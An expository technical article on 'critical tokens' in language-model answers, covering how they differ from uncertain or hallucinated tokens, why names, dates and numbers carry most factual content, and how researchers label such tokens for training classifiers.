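# Critical tokens: predicting which words of a generated answer carry its facts

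## What makes a token critical

A critical token is one of the few words or word fragments in a large language model's answer that determine whether the answer is factually correct. Most are names, dates and quantities. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in this sense in *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models*. They wanted to generate these tokens more carefully than the rest of the text, which first required predicting where the tokens would occur.

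### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A year such as "1911" may be one token or four, depending on how the model's vocabulary splits digits. To continue a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The generating program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

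Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling gives more varied prose, but it also randomizes population figures and birthdays, where variety is unwanted. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the smallest Llama 2 chat model that Jin and colleagues tested gave the right answer 66.7 per cent of the time with sampling and 69.7 per cent with greedy decoding.

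Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a given position. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. An even split between two tokens gives about 0.69, and a model that puts 99 per cent on one token can have an entropy as low as 0.056. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672.

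A model computes its probabilities from hidden states, which are vectors of numbers it produces for each token at each layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these vectors, such as whether an answer is correct.

"Hallucination" has no agreed definition. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a count of 31 distinct frameworks for it and use a very broad definition that covers any error a model makes, including bias and failures of common sense. Labeling single tokens requires a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is content that is false or that the source text does not support.

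### The definition and its looseness

Jin and colleagues start from text classification, where whether a sentence counts as profane often depends on a couple of words. By analogy, critical tokens are the few tokens in a response with "a disproportionately large influence" on its category. A token is therefore critical only relative to some question about the text, so the word that makes an answer rude may not be the one that makes it false.

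For factuality, their list covers numbers, dates, names of people and places, and short phrases that describe facts, natural phenomena or laws. These can vary very little without becoming wrong. For example, an answer can describe a mountain in many acceptable ways, but the height it gives must match reference books almost exactly.

Influence and intolerance of variation are slightly different criteria. The word "not", for example, greatly influences whether a sentence is true. The core of the idea could be restated as follows: a critical token is one whose replacement would probably change whether the answer is factually correct. This definition includes "not", which a labeller working from a list of names and numbers would miss.

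Jin and colleagues use "critical tokens" to mean entity names, locations and the like, because those are the tokens that matter in factual question answering. In their limitations section, they call the term "loosely defined", describe their definition as narrow and practical, and ask for more rigorous ones.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "substantive" and "linking" tokens, based on how much meaning a token carries. In a sentence about baking scones, "15 minute" and "preheated oven" are substantive, while "The" and "which" only keep the sentence flowing. This criterion is vaguer than whether the truth of the answer depends on the token. The paper also concedes that a model may sort tokens differently from a human reader.

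### One sentence, marked three ways

Suppose someone asks a model, "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" and it correctly replies, "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911." There are at least three reasonable ways to mark the important words in this reply, and they give different results.

| Words | Named entity? | Answers the question? | Would a change make the sentence false? |
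|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | yes | no | yes |
| won | no | no | only some changes |
| her | no | no | rarely |
| second | in some taggers | no | yes |
| Nobel Prize | yes | no | yes |
| in (both times) | no | no | rarely |
| Chemistry | usually not | no | yes |
| 1911 | yes | yes | yes |

A named entity is a person, place, organisation or other named thing, and common taggers also count dates and quantities. In "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, in 1911", a tagger will probably miss "Chemistry", because a field of study fits none of the usual classes. But changing it to "Physics" would make the sentence false, since she won the physics prize in 1903.

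Only "1911" answers the question. Orgad and colleagues call such words exact answer tokens. Their example is "Hartford" in a reply that names the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city. They define these tokens as the ones whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, disregarding any text that follows. In practice, they have a language model extract the answer and use the definition only to check the extractions by hand. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) also treats answers as a separate category, sorting generated tokens into answers (exact matches with the reference answer), entities, numbers and function words.

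The last column of the table corresponds to critical tokens and is the least clear-cut. "Won" can be replaced with "received" without making the answer wrong, but not with "declined". Even "Marie" can be replaced with "Maria", the name Curie was born with. "1911" has no synonym. Criticality looks more like a matter of degree than a yes-or-no property, so a yes-or-no label for critical tokens needs a threshold.

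Seven of the eleven words in the sentence are critical by this definition: "Marie", "Curie", "second", "Nobel", "Prize", "Chemistry" and "1911". A one-line factual reply has an unusually high share of critical tokens. In the longer answers used for training, Jin and colleagues labelled about 11 per cent of tokens as critical.

Which tokens are critical also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the model had written "in Physics, in 1911", a lenient grader who looks only for the year would pass it, but a strict grader who checks every claim would not. "Chemistry" is therefore critical for the strict grader, while "1911" is the only critical token for the lenient one. Jin and colleagues use both kinds of grading in their experiments.

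### Critical, uncertain, wrong

A model's uncertainty about a token does not always show whether the token matters or whether the model will get it wrong.

A token can be critical even when the model predicts it correctly and with high probability. For example, in an answer to a question about Marie Curie, "Curie" is almost certain to follow "Marie", but replacing it with another surname would make the sentence false.

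The model may well split its probability between "won" and "received", which makes that position uncertain, but the facts are the same with either word. This harmless uncertainty is common. In the mathematics texts that Wang and colleagues examined, the tokens with the highest average entropy were often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "because". *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than a tenth of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the solution. Many of the others may only vary the phrasing or a detail of the calculation.

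A model can also repeatedly give the same wrong answer. Jin and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 chat model which artist has three children with Jane Asher, whom he married in 1981. The correct answer is Gerald Scarfe, but the model named Paul McCartney under both greedy decoding and sampling. Although two draws are weak evidence of confidence, Orgad and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally. Some errors recur consistently under repeated sampling, while others appear only occasionally among many different answers. Entropy at the critical token would give little warning of the consistent errors.

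A token can also be labelled wrong without being critical, mainly because of how people label errors. If the model had written "in 1903" and an annotator marked the whole phrase as false, the word "in" would be labelled a hallucination even though nothing is wrong with it. Tokens within a name or date can also differ. If the model writes the year digit by digit, "1" and "9" are correct, and "0" is the first error. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found that the first token of a false span (a run of adjacent tokens labelled as one unit) carries a stronger signal of hallucination than the tokens that follow it.

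The two labels differ in practice in what an annotator has to know. To give "1903" a hallucination label, a human or model annotator must find out when Curie won the prize. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a shared task on hallucination detection, prompts a model with verified facts from Wikipedia and has it score each token between 0 (correct) and 1 (hallucinated). *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a critic model, which critiques every answer several times because a single critique is too unreliable.

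Labelling a token as critical doesn't require knowing whether the answer is true. A reader who has never heard of Marie Curie can still see that the year decides whether the reply is right. The year gets the same label whether it is "1911" or "1903", although the hallucination label changes. Jin and colleagues state this explicitly, and they did not check whether the answers they labelled were true.

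Read strictly, the phrase "likely to change whether the answer is correct" fits true answers better than false ones. If the correct year is 1911, nearly any replacement for "1911" makes the answer false, while an incorrect "1903" can be fixed only by replacing it with "1911". It is more sensible to apply the label to the position in the sentence, where almost any value other than the right one would be an error.

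### The other critical tokens

In research on mathematical and logical reasoning, "critical token" means something different. Experimenters change a token, let the model rewrite everything after it, and check whether the final result changes. This test depends on the later text, which Orgad and colleagues' definition leaves out.

The Curie sentence shows how much the effect of changing a token can depend on whether the words after it stay fixed. Changing "second" to "first" and keeping the other words makes the sentence false. If the model writes its own continuation after "first", it may well write "in Physics, in 1903", which makes the sentence true but answers a different question.

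Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) brought the term into this field in *Critical Tokens Matter*. For each token of an incorrect solution, they had the model complete the solution 64 times from that point. The critical token is the first one after which no completion succeeds and the success rate stays below 5 per cent for all later tokens. In their main example, the critical token is "owed", and steering the model towards "paid" at that point makes it much more likely to solve the problem. The critical token often differed from the mistake a human annotator had marked, in 65 of 100 solutions to grade-school problems and 87 of 100 solutions to harder ones.

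In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) start with correct solutions. They replace a token with the model's second choice and then with its third, and call the original critical if both continuations end in a wrong answer. Between 6.7 and 11.6 per cent of tokens met this standard, depending on the model. Numbers made up more than half of the critical tokens in each of the three models whose tokens the researchers sorted by type. Critical tokens did not differ systematically in entropy from ordinary ones, so under this definition too, being critical is distinct from being uncertain.

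In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for tokens at which the chance of reaching the right answer suddenly drops. When factorising 1,092, one model wrote a second 7 instead of a 3, and most continuations from there failed. Of 358 solutions that contained at least one such token, 32.4 per cent still reached the right answer, because a model can correct an error later in the solution.

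Connectives and operators matter far more here than they do in a factual reply. A plus sign in place of a multiplication sign makes every number computed from it wrong, and "therefore" introduces a conclusion where "unless" would introduce an exception. In Lin and colleagues' harder problems, 31 of the 100 critical tokens were operators, more than any other type. Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, replaced a single connective at random in solutions to logic puzzles, and 41.1 per cent of the previously correct solutions came out wrong. On a second set of problems, changing a connective made 22.8 per cent of correct solutions wrong, compared with 13.0 per cent for changing some other high-entropy token.

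The connective's meaning can't be the whole explanation, however. When Park and Lei swapped a connective for another of the same logical class, such as "but" for "however", 21.7 per cent of correct solutions still failed, almost as many as with a random swap. Their results seem to partly measure how easily a model's reasoning changes course at these points, whatever the new word means. In the Curie reply, the rest of the text is fixed, so such a swap wouldn't change the facts.

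## Why names, dates and quantities carry so much of an answer's factual content

Six of the seven critical words in the Marie Curie sentence belong to a name, a date or a number; the exception is "Chemistry". This kind of pattern has four plausible explanations: names and numbers have few acceptable paraphrases; many wrong values would fit in their place; the facts behind them are often arbitrary, so a model can only memorise them; and factual questions mostly ask for them.

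These explanations cover both why a word matters to an answer's correctness (it has few paraphrases) and why it is likely to be wrong (the fact it states is arbitrary). Most of the available evidence consists of error counts, which are better for measuring how often names and numbers are wrong than how much they matter.

### Few acceptable paraphrases

Jin and colleagues are broadly right that names, dates and numbers can vary very little, although they do have equivalents. "7 November 1867" can become "November 7th, 1867", "Marie Curie" can become "Maria Skłodowska-Curie", and a mountain's height can be given in feet.

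A program can handle most of these equivalents, unlike paraphrases of ordinary prose. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) graded short answers from language models in *FactNet*, a collection of facts linked to the Wikipedia passages that state them. They converted date formats and units and matched alternative names before comparing each answer with the reference value. No similar list of conversions could cover all the correct ways to explain why the sky is blue.

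How much a value can vary also depends on how precise the answer is. "In autumn" fits about ninety possible birthdays, while "30 September" fits only one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that current tests encourage the precise version. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Models trained to do well on these tests may therefore produce exact dates where a vaguer phrase would be safer. If so, some critical tokens appear because of how people grade models, and a more cautious answer would contain fewer.

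### Many wrong values fit the same place

Any of 365 dates makes a fluent ending to "Marie Curie was born on". Kalai and colleagues show how this affects a model's error rate by treating the model as a classifier of statements. The classifier counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but false statements. They then consider how often it would misjudge a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones. This gives a lower bound on the share of false statements that the model generates:

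err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text.

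No classifier can do much better than chance on birthdays that the training text never mentions, so err_iiv is close to one half. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is less than 0.01, even if "I don't know" also counts as valid. The bound is then close to 1, so nearly every such birthday the model generates will be wrong.

A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound falls to zero or below, which makes it useless. Kalai and colleagues use separate theorems for such questions. The model may know as little about the answer as it does about the birthday, but a guess will be right half the time. A model that doesn't know the answer will therefore make far more errors on a date or a surname than on a choice between two options.

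However, the chance of an error depends on how many of the fluent alternatives are wrong, not just on how many there are. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actress Taral Hicks that lists three of her films, "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". The list could have started with any of them, so the model spreads its probability over several titles and the token entropy is high, although all of the titles are correct.

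### Facts that no rule supplies

A model can work out some facts from rules, such as whether 91 is a prime number. Others are arbitrary, such as a person's date of birth, which can't be worked out from their name. Kalai and Vempala drew this contrast in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their examples of arbitrary facts include the titles of published articles and who ate what, when and where. If such a fact is missing from the training data, a model usually can't determine it.

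In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each invented a different title and gave a wrong year.

How often a fact appears in the training data should matter too. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model's hallucination rate to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument relies on an old statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If many items have appeared exactly once, many others have probably not appeared at all. *Innovation* (2026) restates the 2023 result in these terms,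 saying that under certain assumptions about how facts are distributed, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the total probability of the facts missing from its training data.

This explains why dates and names are often wrong, but arbitrary facts and named entities are different categories. A model can get a number wrong even when it had nothing to memorise. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains all the information needed to find it.

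Arbitrary facts can also appear in ordinary words. An earlier version of the *HalluEntity* paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), includes a hand-annotated biography of Marianne McAndrew. The researchers marked her birth date, her birthplace, "American" and "singer" as false, and "actress" as true. Someone's occupation is as arbitrary as their birthday, and a model has to memorise both, but only the birthday is a named entity.

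### Errors in 157 biographies

Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity to test whether a model's uncertainty can reveal which parts of a text are false. They started with the responses of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to 183 requests for biographies, and removed the refusals, which left 157 biographies. An earlier project, FActScore, had already split these into atomic facts, short sentences that each make one claim, and checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia page.

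The researchers then had to find the words in the original text that made each false claim wrong. They had GPT-4o divide the biographies into short units, such as "strategic thinking" or a full date, and mark each unit true or false according to the atomic facts. They checked and corrected the results by hand. When GPT-4o marked a unit as true but FActScore had found no support for the claim in Wikipedia, they checked the claim on Google.

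The result was 18,785 units, about 120 per biography, averaging 1.63 words each. Fifteen per cent were hallucinated. The researchers call all the units "entities", but they include words like "is" and "an", and most are not named entities in the usual sense.

Yeh and colleagues also used an automatic tagger to sort the words by class. The last column of the table below, which is not in their paper, is each class's share of the words multiplied by its error rate.

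| Word class | Share of all words | Error rate | False words per 100 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 1.6 |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 5.9 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 5.7 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 2.1 |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% | 1.8 |

Numbers are the class of word most likely to be wrong, but they are too rare to account for many of the errors. Common nouns are slightly more likely to be wrong than proper nouns and account for slightly more of the errors.

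Words outside named entities make up 73.8 per cent of the text and have an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which gives about 13.4 false words per 100. The paper reports that named entities account for a third of the words, but its figures leave only 26.2 per cent. It describes their error rate as nearly double that of other words, but even at exactly double, they would contribute only about 9.5 false words per 100.

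Named entities therefore have the highest density of false words, but most false words are elsewhere in the text. A fact-checker who looked only at named entities would read about a quarter of the text and find roughly two-fifths of the false words.

The count of false words outside named entities is probably somewhat inflated, because a false unit can contain neutral words. If a unit like "his roles in soap operas", from the researchers' examples, is false, all five words count as false, including "in". This may be why prepositions have an error rate as high as 11.7 per cent, even though the researchers treated neutral words such as "in" and "on" as true when they stood alone.

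Person names had an error rate of 13.4 per cent, lower than any other type of named entity and lower than words outside named entities. Yeh and colleagues think this is because the prompt for each biography gave ChatGPT the person's name. The name is critical, since replacing it would make most of the biography false, but a model can copy it from the prompt. Errors seem to depend less on the type of word than on whether the model has to supply the information itself.

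Position in the sentence may matter for the same reason. The error rate was 9 per cent in the first six words of a sentence, 25 per cent in the middle and 36 per cent in the last six words. English sentences often start with what the reader already knows and end with something new. One sentence in the data reads "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." There is little to get wrong in the first four words. The date that follows was correct, but the place was wrong.

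These figures come from an old model and only one kind of text, biographies. Current models may make far fewer errors, and of different kinds. Biographies also contain an unusual number of names, dates, places and occupations, so the proportions could be quite different in medical advice or an explanation of a legal rule.

### Dates are harder than measurements

Newer evidence suggests that "names and numbers" is too broad a category. Shen and colleagues took 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and turned them into questions such as "When was Albert Einstein born?" They used 500 facts of each of four types and gave the models no documents to consult. These are GPT-4o's results for facts in English:

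| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations to people and organisations | 31.7% |
| Measurements | 16.5% |
| Locations | 12.8% |

GPT-4o declined to answer only about 2.5 per cent of the questions, so these differences don't come from refusing some types more often than others. The four rates average 23.8 per cent, slightly more than the 22.4 per cent the paper reports for English overall. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is too small to affect the ranking.

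Measurements had a low error rate, yet numbers were the most error-prone class in HalluEntity. Both sets of results are consistent with dates being the main problem, because many of the numbers in a biography are parts of dates. In Yeh and colleagues' chart of entity types, which appears to run from most to least frequent, dates come second and plain counts seventh.

The difference between dates and locations fits the idea that arbitrary facts are harder. A model can often infer someone's birthplace from their surname or language, but almost never their date of birth. The error rate also rose to 44.1 per cent for facts from the languages with the least coverage in Wikipedia, which is expected if models learn a fact better when it appears more often in their training data. But Shen and colleagues did not count how often each fact appeared there, and models are also generally weaker in these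 languages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the ranking of the four types is more likely to apply to current models than the error rates are.

### What happens inside the model

If models have to memorise names and numbers, producing them should depend more on stored knowledge than producing "the" or "of" does. *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026) provides some evidence for this. The paper mainly presents a method for generating more accurate text, but it also analyses different kinds of tokens in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

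The researchers switched off the feed-forward blocks in seven consecutive layers of each model. Earlier work had linked these blocks, which process each token separately, to recalling facts. They measured how much the log-probability of each token fell. A large fall means the model relied on those blocks to produce the token. In correct replies to trivia questions, the fall was consistently large for answers, named entities and numbers, and close to zero for function words such as "the".

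Answer tokens were bound to score highly because the researchers had chosen the seven layers that did the most damage to the correct answers when switched off. The high values for other names and numbers are more informative, although function words are an easy comparison because grammar alone often determines them. The analysis did not include verbs, adjectives or common nouns as separate groups, so it can't show whether "1911" depends more on stored knowledge than "singer" does.

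Switching off the attention modules, which pass information between positions in the text, also lowered the log-probability of factual tokens more than that of function words. The average gap was 7.1, compared with 9.9 for the feed-forward blocks. Names and numbers may be easily disrupted whichever part of the model the researchers disable.

### How much comes from the method

Names and numbers seem to dominate partly because of how researchers choose their questions and labels. Shen and colleagues asked only questions whose answer is a date, a name, a measurement or a place. Such questions are practical because a program can check a short, exact answer. The exact answer tokens in such a test are therefore names and numbers by design, and a benchmark of "why" questions would have different ones.

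The choice of error categories can have a similar effect. In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers annotate 75,000 passages from 15 models, sorting the errors into six predefined categories: wrong numbers, wrong places, confused time periods, invented people, misread acronyms and invented quotations. None of the categories covers faulty explanations or misplaced negations, so the data don't measure how common those are.

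Invented quotations were nevertheless by far the largest category, at about 42,500 of some 113,000 annotated sentences, or 38 per cent. (The paper gives a total of 129,000, but one of its column totals is exactly twice the sum of its entries.) In one example, a model falsely quoted the head of Pfizer as calling the company's vaccine "a giant leap for humanity". The name and job are real, but the invented quotation consists of ordinary words.

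HalluEntity's labelling rule also moves some errors from verbs to names. Under the instructions in Yeh and colleagues' earlier version, when several atomic facts have the same structure, the labeller first marks the units that differ between them and treats the shared words as true. Suppose a biography says that someone directed two films in which they only acted. Both atomic facts are false, and they differ only in the film titles, so the labeller marks the titles as hallucinated and "directed" as true, although "directed" is the only word that needs to change. The harmless words inside long false units have the opposite effect on the figures, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

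The same problem affects labels for critical tokens, since a labeller who follows Jin and colleagues' list will mostly mark names, dates and numbers.

A better test would replace words of every type in a factual answer, without singling any type out, and check after each replacement whether the answer had become false. Ruan and colleagues' replacement test on mathematical solutions comes close to this, and numbers still made up most of the critical tokens. This suggests that the importance of numbers is not just a product of labelling, although one would expect numbers to matter in mathematics, whatever their role in prose.

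### True names in false sentences

A sentence can be false even when every name and number in it is real. "Irène Joliot-Curie was Marie Curie's sister" names two real people, but Irène was Marie's daughter. A tagger would mark both names and ignore "sister".

Which word is wrong here depends on the question. If someone had asked how the two women were related, the error would be "sister". If they had asked for the name of Marie Curie's sister, the error would be "Irène Joliot-Curie", and "Bronisława Dłuska" would correct it. A relation links several words, and changing any one of them can make it true or false, so the error may not belong to a single token.

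False relations like this are common. Shen and colleagues attributed 34 per cent of the wrong answers in their test to confusion between entities, often related ones with similar names. Another 28 per cent involved substituted dates, such as a person's date of death in place of their date of birth. Only 14 per cent were invented values with no clear source. Checking whether a name or date exists would catch few of these errors. In one of Rawte and colleagues' examples, a British prime minister visits the Pentagon during a trip to India. Both places exist, but the example wrongly puts the Pentagon in India.

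Looking for critical tokens among names and numbers can still work despite these errors. When the question asks for a name or a date, a false relation will appear as a wrong name or date, and a classifier that has learned to mark such tokens will mark the right ones. The classifier is more likely to fail when the names come from the question and the model supplies the relation between them.

Negation is even harder to mark. "Pierre Curie did not share the 1903 prize" is false only because of "not", since the name, the year and the verb are all correct. If a model instead omits a "not" that the sentence needs, there may be no wrong word to mark, and correcting the sentence means adding a token.

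A faulty explanation may contain no names or numbers. "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" uses only common words, and replacing any one of them would not turn it into a good account of how air scatters light. An explanation can also be wrong when each of its parts is right. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, but the claim that she won in 1911 because she had won in 1903 is false. An annotator who splits that claim into atomic facts could find both prizes and both years correct and miss the error, which is in the word "because".

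## Labelling the critical tokens in an answer

To train a classifier that predicts critical tokens, researchers first need a large set of answers with those tokens already marked. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose questions whose answers contain checkable facts.
2. Have a language model answer them.
3. Decide on a rule for what counts as critical.
4. Apply the rule to extract the critical phrases from each answer.
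5. Find those phrases in the answer again and give every token a yes or a no.
6. Have people check a sample of the labels.

### Jin and colleagues' dataset

Jin and colleagues used one model, Llama 2 70B Chat, for nearly all of this work. Given a Wikipedia article, the model wrote five factual questions about it and answered each one. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true. The model then extracted the critical tokens from each answer as JSON, a machine-readable format, and a program mapped them back onto the answer. The researchers chose factual questions because they expected the answers to contain more critical tokens than, say, a poem.

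The resulting dataset has 131,180 question-and-answer pairs for training and 7,287 for validation and testing. About 3 million tokens have a positive label, which is about 11 per cent of all labels and implies a total of roughly 27 million. Across all pairs, the average is about 197 labels per pair, of which about 22 are positive. If the 3 million refers only to the training pairs, the averages are 208 and 23.

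Llama 2 splits every number into single digits, so a date like "7 November 1867" takes at least six tokens. The 22 critical tokens in an average answer may therefore cover only about ten names, dates and figures.

It is unclear whether the 197 labels include the words of the question. Jin and colleagues describe each input as the tokens of a question and an answer, and the output as a sequence of labels, which could cover both. But their training formula predicts each label from the whole question and the answer so far, which suggests that only answer tokens have labels. The share of critical tokens would be similar either way. If each question added 15 negative labels, the answer would have about 182 tokens, 12 per cent of them critical.

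### Three rules for one sentence

Jin and colleagues ask a language model to list the critical tokens in an answer, and label whatever it lists. Two common alternatives are to run a tagger, which sorts words into grammatical classes and types of named entity, and to extract only the words that answer the question. Here is roughly how each rule would label "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911", the reply to a question about when she won it.

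| Rule | Marks | Misses | Could over-mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | Marie Curie, Nobel Prize, 1911, perhaps "second" | Chemistry | "one" in "one of the best-known scientists" |
| Language model | Marie Curie, second Nobel Prize, Chemistry, 1911 | probably nothing here | "won" or "in", if it lists longer phrases |
| Exact answer | 1911 | the other six critical words | very little |

A tagger runs quickly, takes little compute and labels consistently. *Look Before You Leap* uses spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to find named entities and function words, and a pattern search to find numbers. A search for digits finds "1911" but not "second". Marking every noun would catch "Chemistry", but in a longer answer it would also catch "way" and "example".

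Unlike a tagger, a language model can label words like "Chemistry" and "not" as critical, but which words it labels depends heavily on the prompt. *FARCA* (2026), a method for training models to be more factual, uses GPT-4o to split each sentence into atomic facts and copy the shortest piece of text that expresses each one. A prompt for whole facts will probably return more verbs and prepositions than one for names and numbers. Jin and colleagues don't give their extraction prompt. They say that Llama 2 can find critical tokens because these are often named entities and numbers, so its labels may not differ much from a tagger's, though they did not compare the two.

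The exact-answer rule is the narrowest. Orgad and colleagues first search the reply for the known correct answer. If it isn't there, they ask a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, to extract the answer, trying up to five times to get a string that occurs in the reply. They drop the question if every attempt fails. When they had four models extract the answers from their own replies to 1,000 trivia questions, between 95 and 99 per cent of the extractions succeeded.

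This procedure uses a search to find the answer in most correct replies, but it needs a model to find the answer in wrong ones. If the model tends to include a few extra words, the labels will contain a clue about whether the reply is correct. That would be a problem for a classifier that is supposed to predict only whether a token matters.

The exact-answer rule also produces far fewer positive labels. In the answers studied in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), 3.9 per cent of tokens belong to the correct answer, while 11 per cent of tokens in Jin and colleagues' data are critical. The two datasets contain different kinds of answers, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The rule suits trivia questions with one answer but is not much use for a request like "Tell me about Marie Curie", where no single phrase is the answer.

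Ruan and colleagues' replacement test for mathematical solutions comes closest to the definition of a critical token, but it requires a known correct answer and a lot of computing. Testing all 27 million tokens in Jin and colleagues' dataset, with two alternatives per token, would take about 55 million continuations. For factual answers, it might be more sensible to run the test on a few hundred replies and use the results to check a rule that takes less computing.

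### From phrases back to tokens

A JSON list of phrases doesn't contain their positions, so a program has to find each phrase in the answer. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared this method with two others. In one, the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the relevant phrases. In the other, it gives the character positions where each phrase starts and ends.

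When Llama 3.3 70B marked people, places and organisations, tagging had an F1 score of 82.8, listing phrases 81.7 and giving positions 27.7. F1 is high only if a model marks most of what it should and little else. Giving positions requires counting characters, which models are bad at. Listing phrases is nearly as accurate as tagging and usually takes less text, because the model doesn't have to repeat the whole answer.

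However, a listed phrase is only useful if the model copies it exactly. Semin and colleagues note that models tend to fix typos, change capital letters and correct false statements as they copy. Suppose an answer says that Curie won her second prize in 1903, but the labelling model lists the year as 1911. The program can't find "1911" in the answer, so "1903" gets a negative label. Such errors would mostly affect false answers, so the labels would depend partly on whether the answer is true. Jin and colleagues don't report how many phrases their program failed to find.

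Figures from other projects suggest that matching typically fails for a few per cent of claims or phrases. In *MUCH*, a set of answers for testing hallucination detectors, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier method that could not match about 5 per cent of its claims to tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* has a model revise each phrase until it matches the text exactly, which recovers 98.1 per cent of the phrases.

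*PersianAnonymizer* (2026), which labels personal details in Persian messages, accepts an approximate match if the two strings are at least 60 per cent similar. Fewer than 5 per cent of its annotations needed this, and about 1 per cent remained unmatched. Approximate matching is riskier for numbers because different years, such as "1911" and "1914", can share three of four digits, so the program could mark the wrong one. Semin and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the labelling model's output to strings that occur in the text.

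Even an exact copy of a phrase may match more than one place, as when a search for "2" also finds the first digit of "2002". Semin and colleagues tested this with random sequences of English words in which the model had to select some occurrences of a pattern and ignore others. Llama 3.3 70B scored 48.5 when it only listed the phrases, and 86.5 when it also gave the number of each occurrence (first, second and so on). Numbering the occurrences made little difference for ordinary names, which mostly appeared only once per text. Marking every "Curie" in a long answer about Marie Curie is mostly harmless, unlike marking every "2".

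The program then has to convert the matched characters into tokens. It can't simply compare the tokens of the phrase with those of the answer, because the same text can be split in different ways. A model may read "Hello." as "Hello" and a full stop, but write it as "Hel", "lo" and a full stop. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, a training method for reducing hallucinations, describe a careful way of handling this:

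1. Search for the exact phrase. If that fails, ignore Markdown formatting, then spaces, and finally formatting, spaces and differences in punctuation together.
2. Split the whole answer into tokens again and compare them with the tokens that the model originally wrote.
3. If they are the same, use the tokenizer's record of which characters belong to each token.
4. If they differ, decode the original tokens one by one to work out which characters each of them produced.

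Some tokens lie only partly inside a phrase. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* marks a token if any part of it overlaps the phrase. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) transfers grammatical tags from words to tokens by giving each token the tag of the word it overlaps most. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) has its labelling model give all pieces of a word, such as "babys" and "itting", the same label.

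Jin and colleagues expected their labels to work for other models as long as the tokenizers were not very different. Storing the labels as character positions would make them less dependent on the tokenizer, because a program could convert the positions into any tokenizer's tokens.

### When the phrase is longer than the fact

A correct mapping can still label too many tokens as critical. If the labelling model lists "born in 2002", every token in the phrase gets a positive label, including "in". The four digits of the year should all be positive, though, even if only the last one is wrong, because changing any of them gives a different year.

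Dentan and colleagues give the example of an incorrect price, $1,699, which a model splits into "$", "1", "," and "699". They consider it arbitrary whether to label the dollar sign and the comma as false, since both could appear in the correct price, so they label short claims instead of tokens. It is easier to decide which of these tokens are critical. The dollar sign is critical because replacing it with "€" changes the price, while the comma can be removed without changing it.

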